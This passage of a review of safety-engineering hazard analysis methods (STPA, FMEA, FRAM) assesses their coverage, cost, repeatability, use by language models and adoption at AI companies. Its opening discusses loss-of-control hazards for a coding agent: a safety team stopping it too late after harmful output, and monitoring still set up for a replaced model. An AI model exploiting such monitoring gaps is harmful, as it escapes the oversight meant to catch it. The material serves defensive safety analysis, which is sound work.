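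- **Unsafe control action:** the safety team stops the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output
- **Loss scenarios:** the team recognises the problem but its decision process takes too long; the warning reaches the team late

The constraint covers a changing model even if the analyst can't predict how it will change, but meeting the constraint still requires testing for unknown abilities, which is difficult. In practice, "at all times" would probably mean treating every new model as a signpost and restricting its use until the company has tested it and adjusted the safeguards.

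The study also notes that when a company replaces its model, the agent's behaviour may change overnight while the monitoring is still set up for the previous version. The analysts identified this pattern with FRAM, the method that looks at everyday variation in how people and machines work. They had already found the hazard with STPA, and FRAM showed one way it could arise. Diemert and Weber's extra step might have led to the same finding, since an analyst would have had to classify the replacement as a change and consider its effects.

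The analysts needed to adapt STPA very little, but a full diagram of the company's monitoring, code review and access controls would have been too dense to use, so they combined these into a few broad control loops. They also could not confirm from public documents that any of the hazards occur in a real company.

Building the study's FRAM model also meant choosing a timescale. The model treats the company's policies as stable during a single coding task, which is reasonable for a few hours of work, but one of the study's main findings is that those policies drift over several months. An analyst who diagrams a single task therefore needs to record which conditions the diagram treats as fixed and decide when someone should recheck them.

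## What is known about coverage, cost and repeatability

Leveson and Thomas report that many people have compared STPA with older methods such as fault trees and FMEA. They say that in all of these comparisons STPA found every cause the older methods found, plus many more, often involving software or parts that had not failed. They add that STPA was "much less costly in terms of time and resources".

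The handbook gives no figures for these claims. A footnote refers readers to presentations at MIT's STPA workshops, whose speakers are probably keener on the method than most engineers. The claim about coverage is very strong, since a single cause that FMEA found and STPA missed would disprove it.

In 2014, Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with ARP 4761, the aviation industry's recommended process for safety assessment, on an aircraft's wheel brakes. ARP 4761 includes both FMEA and fault trees. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015), STPA identified hazards that the standard process omitted, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations. This supports the claim that STPA finds more hazards, but STPA's own developers ran the comparison, and an ordinary team might not do as well.

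### An experiment with students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran an experiment at the University of Stuttgart with 21 students, who did not know what the researchers expected to find. In three groups of seven, the students analysed the software of train doors, anti-lock brakes and the TCAS collision warning system. Each group used fault trees on one system, FMEA on another and STPA on the third, and no two groups used the same method on the same system.

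Before each task, the students had about two hours of training in the method and then two hours to agree on a list of safety requirements for the software. The table gives the averages for each method.

| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements reported | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the different types of requirement | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

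STPA produced the most requirements but took the longest, contrary to the handbook's claim about cost. It took 23% longer than FMEA and produced about 36% more requirements, so it produced more per hour. The STPA groups used almost all of their two hours, so without the limit they might have found more requirements or taken even longer.

The experiment cannot confirm that STPA finds everything the other methods find. The shares in the first row add up to 100%. If this is because the methods had no requirements in common, STPA missed more than half of the total. More likely, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted a shared requirement once for each method that produced it, in which case the shares do not show how much the lists overlapped.

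The comparison also calls for caution because it uses only nine lists of requirements, three for each method, and a long list may contain trivial requirements. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements into types partly by Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA. Their research group was also developing software for STPA. Still, the students were beginners and rated STPA about as easy to use as the other methods, so the result is more relevant to a new team than a comparison by experts would be.

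### FMEA and STPA on an image generator

Train doors and brakes cause physical accidents. The comparison closest to diffuse harm is *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), which applied unmodified FMEA and STPA to text-to-image tools. It used the interviews and artists' workshops that later went into PHASE's storyboard case.

For the FMEA, the lead author listed the steps of each process and asked how each could go wrong. A step that removes adult content from the training data, for example, might remove nothing, too little or too much. The analyst also scores each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how likely it is and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores to rank the failures. The scales came from the car industry, so their fit with a loss such as creativity is doubtful.

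| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Making a storyboard | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals don't show that the methods are equally thorough. The lists were not meant to be complete, and the lead author examined only some of the steps and commands. A failure mode is also a different kind of item from an unsafe control action.

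Both methods showed that a filter for removing foreign words from the training data could also remove new English words. Marginalised groups often coin such words, so artists from those groups might find the tool less useful. The lead author found this diffuse harm with FMEA simply by asking what happens when a filter removes too much. Twelve of the 22 failure modes for the training data had clear social or ethical implications.

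STPA found additional problems that arise between teams. For example, the team responsible for ethical requirements might send them too late for the product team to act on, or the product team might never see the results from a filter another team designed. This fits the handbook's claim that STPA finds more. But Rismani and colleagues did not match the two lists item by item, so their comparison doesn't show whether STPA found everything that FMEA did. The same person also did both analyses from the same material, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other.

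The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage, or 60 to 72 hours for all six analyses. Neither method was clearly faster. These hours don't include the interviews and workshops, which an analyst inside the company might not need. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they validated their findings by comparing them with published research, which can confirm known problems but is little help with new ones.

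In later work, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon dropped FMEA and adapted STPA, which led to PHASE. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a 2026 study of a coding agent, compared three systems methods and found their results complementary. Its analysts had already rejected FMEA and fault trees because these methods trace harm to failing parts. This argument is reasonable, but they did not test it, and the image study suggests that FMEA can find social harms if the analyst applies it to the steps of a process.

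None of these studies compares an adapted form of STPA, such as PHASE, with the original.

### Agreement between analysts

A finding that STPA beats FMEA means less if the results of two STPA teams would differ just as much. Neither the Stuttgart experiment nor the image study can show whether they would, because no two groups of students in the experiment used the same method on the same system, and one person led all the image analyses. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* predicts that different analysts would draw different control structures and list different hazards from the same sources. It describes this variation as normal for qualitative methods, which make an analyst's judgements open to inspection but do not remove them. The prediction is an opinion based on experience, and the study did not test it.

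Some figures on repeatability come from language models, which can redo an analysis cheaply. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026) had five models carry out STPA on automatic emergency braking, a medical infusion pump and the landing system of a drone. The models' averages ranged from 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. The tool that ran the models allowed little freedom in step 3, because it created a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and a model had to fill each slot or explain why it did not apply. But the models drew their own control structures, so much of the gap probably arose because some drew more controllers and commands than others.

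The counts varied less between repeat runs of the same model. Four of the models redid the analyses twice with different random seeds, and in 11 of 12 cases the standard deviation of the count was at most 12% of the average.

Repeated analyses can produce similar numbers of unsafe control actions but cover different topics. In another test, the tool analysed itself three times under each of five sets of instructions, and the researchers checked whether the same 29 topics came up each time. They measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Under the longest instructions, the number of unsafe control actions varied by only 2.4%, but kappa was 0.54, the lowest of the five. Under slightly shorter instructions, the number varied by 14.6% and kappa was 0.82.

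Measured agreement also depends on how researchers decide that two items match. The tool at first compared items by their identifiers, and it reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. Its replacement rule ignores small words and divides the number of words two items share by the number of different words in both. A score above 0.4 counts as a match. Two illustrative entries about the steam valve show the weakness of this rule:

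- Operator does not close valve after rupture
- Operator leaves valve open when tube bursts

An engineer would see the same danger in both statements, but they share only two words out of eight, "operator" and "valve", so they score 0.25 and do not match. When the researchers used a program that compares meanings, match rates for losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints rose by 43 to 61 percentage points.

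A test with human teams would face the same difficulty. A more basic problem is that the same event can belong in step 3 or step 4, depending on how a team draws its diagram, as with the sepsis alarm. Comparing the dangerous events each team found by the end of the analysis, or the changes it recommended, would be fairer than comparing the lists step by step.

### How well language models do the work

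Researchers have used language models mainly to save time on steps 3 and 4, where the number of items grows quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small system with five components and 20 commands. If every command can be unsafe in four ways, and each of those has four kinds of loss scenario, the analyst has to write 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios.

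They summarise two earlier tests in which about half or less of the models' output was correct. In their own test, they gave GPT-4o the handbook's control diagram of aircraft brakes as an image, along with human-written losses and hazards. The model wrote 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios, and people familiar with STPA graded them.

| Grade | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios |
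|---|---|---|
| Correct and useful | 39 | 49 |
| Correct but useless | 6 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 5 | 0 |

The near-perfect result for loss scenarios is largely due to generous grading. The handbook's list of sample hazards covers several systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned hazards from systems other than the aircraft brakes under analysis. In one, a satellite communication error prevents the collection of scientific data. The graders still marked all 22 as correct and useful. Not counting them leaves 27 useful scenarios out of 50. The paper's sample scenarios also give single causes, such as a structural failure of the wing, and Leveson and Thomas warn against bare lists of this kind.

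Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's training data may have included the handbook. They also measured only errors in the text the model produced, so their figures exclude omissions.

The model did better at a simpler task, deciding which hazards can lead to which losses in the handbook's examples. It found every link that Leveson and Thomas had recorded. For radiation therapy, it proposed eight links where the handbook has four, and at least one of the extra links looks right. The handbook lists unnecessary radiation exposure of non-patients as a hazard but does not link it to the loss that covers injury to non-patients. Any second reader might have noticed this, and using a language model as that reader costs little.

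Chen and Fleming (2026) measured omissions directly in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*. They asked several models to find all the sensors, actuators and controllers described in 100 patents and compared the answers with a reference list. The models found 65.6% of the components on average with a single query. Combining the answers to four differently worded queries raised this to 92.1%.

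If the four queries had missed components independently, together they would have found about 98.6% of them, since 0.344⁴ is about 0.014. They actually found fewer, which suggests that some components are hard to find however the question is worded. An analyst who relied on such a list would miss about one component in 13, along with every unsafe control action that involves it. Chen and Fleming tested only the search for components, which is easier to score than judging whether a command is dangerous.

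All of these tests concern physical or technical systems. Hong and colleagues, whose hiking chatbot is closer to everyday AI products, also found language models effective at working through a checklist of unsafe control actions, though they expect practitioners to review the results. Raeisdanaei and colleagues note that the Hong study did not survey the quality of its output at scale.

Companies have since released much stronger models than GPT-4o, and the error rates would probably be lower now. Stronger models' output still needs review, and a more thorough model can produce more to review. If each of the 183 unsafe control actions from the most prolific model in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* led to four loss scenarios, a reviewer who spent five minutes on each scenario would need 61 hours for a single system.

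Some of the review can be automated. The tool in that study runs eight checks, including checks for vague words such as "adequate" and for safety standards it cannot verify. It will not produce a PDF report until the analysis passes or an engineer records a reason for overriding the result. The checks mostly concern the form of an entry and cannot establish whether a danger is real. When one model left eight answers unfinished, the tool recorded them as "not applicable", so a reviewer would have to check the empty slots as well as the full ones.

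### Whether better guidance would lead to wider use

Written instructions can make a large difference, at least to a language model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* tested its tool on 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, such as invented citations or skipped types of unsafe control action. The answers averaged 1.03 out of 2 without special instructions and 1.85 with 21 principles written for hazard analysis. A general list of principles about being helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect. The test measured whether the model avoided known mistakes, not whether it found more hazards.

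People also seem able to follow STPA after a short introduction. The Stuttgart students did so with two hours of training and step-by-step instructions. But they also had written descriptions of each system and time set aside for the task, and teams that build AI often have neither.

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* reports interviews from the summer of 2022 with 30 people who dealt with the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and only two were engineers. The interviewer introduced FMEA and STPA for about five minutes each and discussed each for ten minutes.

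The participants liked the structure that both methods offered, but many doubted that their companies would use them. Companies rewarded product teams for launching products and research teams for publishing papers. The people who assessed risks often worked outside the team that could fix them and had no power to delay a launch. Four of the six companies had formal ethics reviews, though adoption was uneven where they were optional. One product manager thought a company would need to "hire an entirely new type of person" to do this work.

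STPA seemed harder to introduce than FMEA. Many participants already used something like FMEA, but parts of STPA were unfamiliar and needed cooperation between teams. One scientist said it was very difficult to get people to "write down a model of the entire system", which is roughly what step 2 requires. In their 2023 comparison, Rismani and colleagues suggest that the people who run a process, such as preparing training data, can do an FMEA of it themselves. STPA needs someone who understands the work of several teams, and few people in a large company have both that understanding and the time.

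An earlier study by Martelaro and colleagues, based on eight interviews, reached similar conclusions. It found that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning, and that weak incentives, the industry's speed and a tendency to underestimate the effort hindered hazard analysis.

Guidance is still part of the problem. Participants in the 2022 interviews asked for simple processes and translations of safety engineering terms. A programme manager described teams that tried to assess risks on their own and struggled with questions such as "What's fair enough?" PHASE meets some of these requests, though Rismani and colleagues accept that guidelines alone would not overcome a lack of incentives and resources. Most engineers who enjoyed Google's three-day workshop did not go on to analyse their own systems, which supports this view.

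*Who Analyses the Analyser?* treats cost, rather than value, as the main obstacle to wider use of STPA. The interviews suggest that value is also in question, because participants were interested in exploring STPA only if they saw concrete evidence that it worked. The image study is the closest to such evidence for diffuse harm, and it found that FMEA, which many interviewees already understood, uncovered much of the same harm. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires STPA, so its supporters inside a company still have to persuade a product team to spend time on it before a launch.
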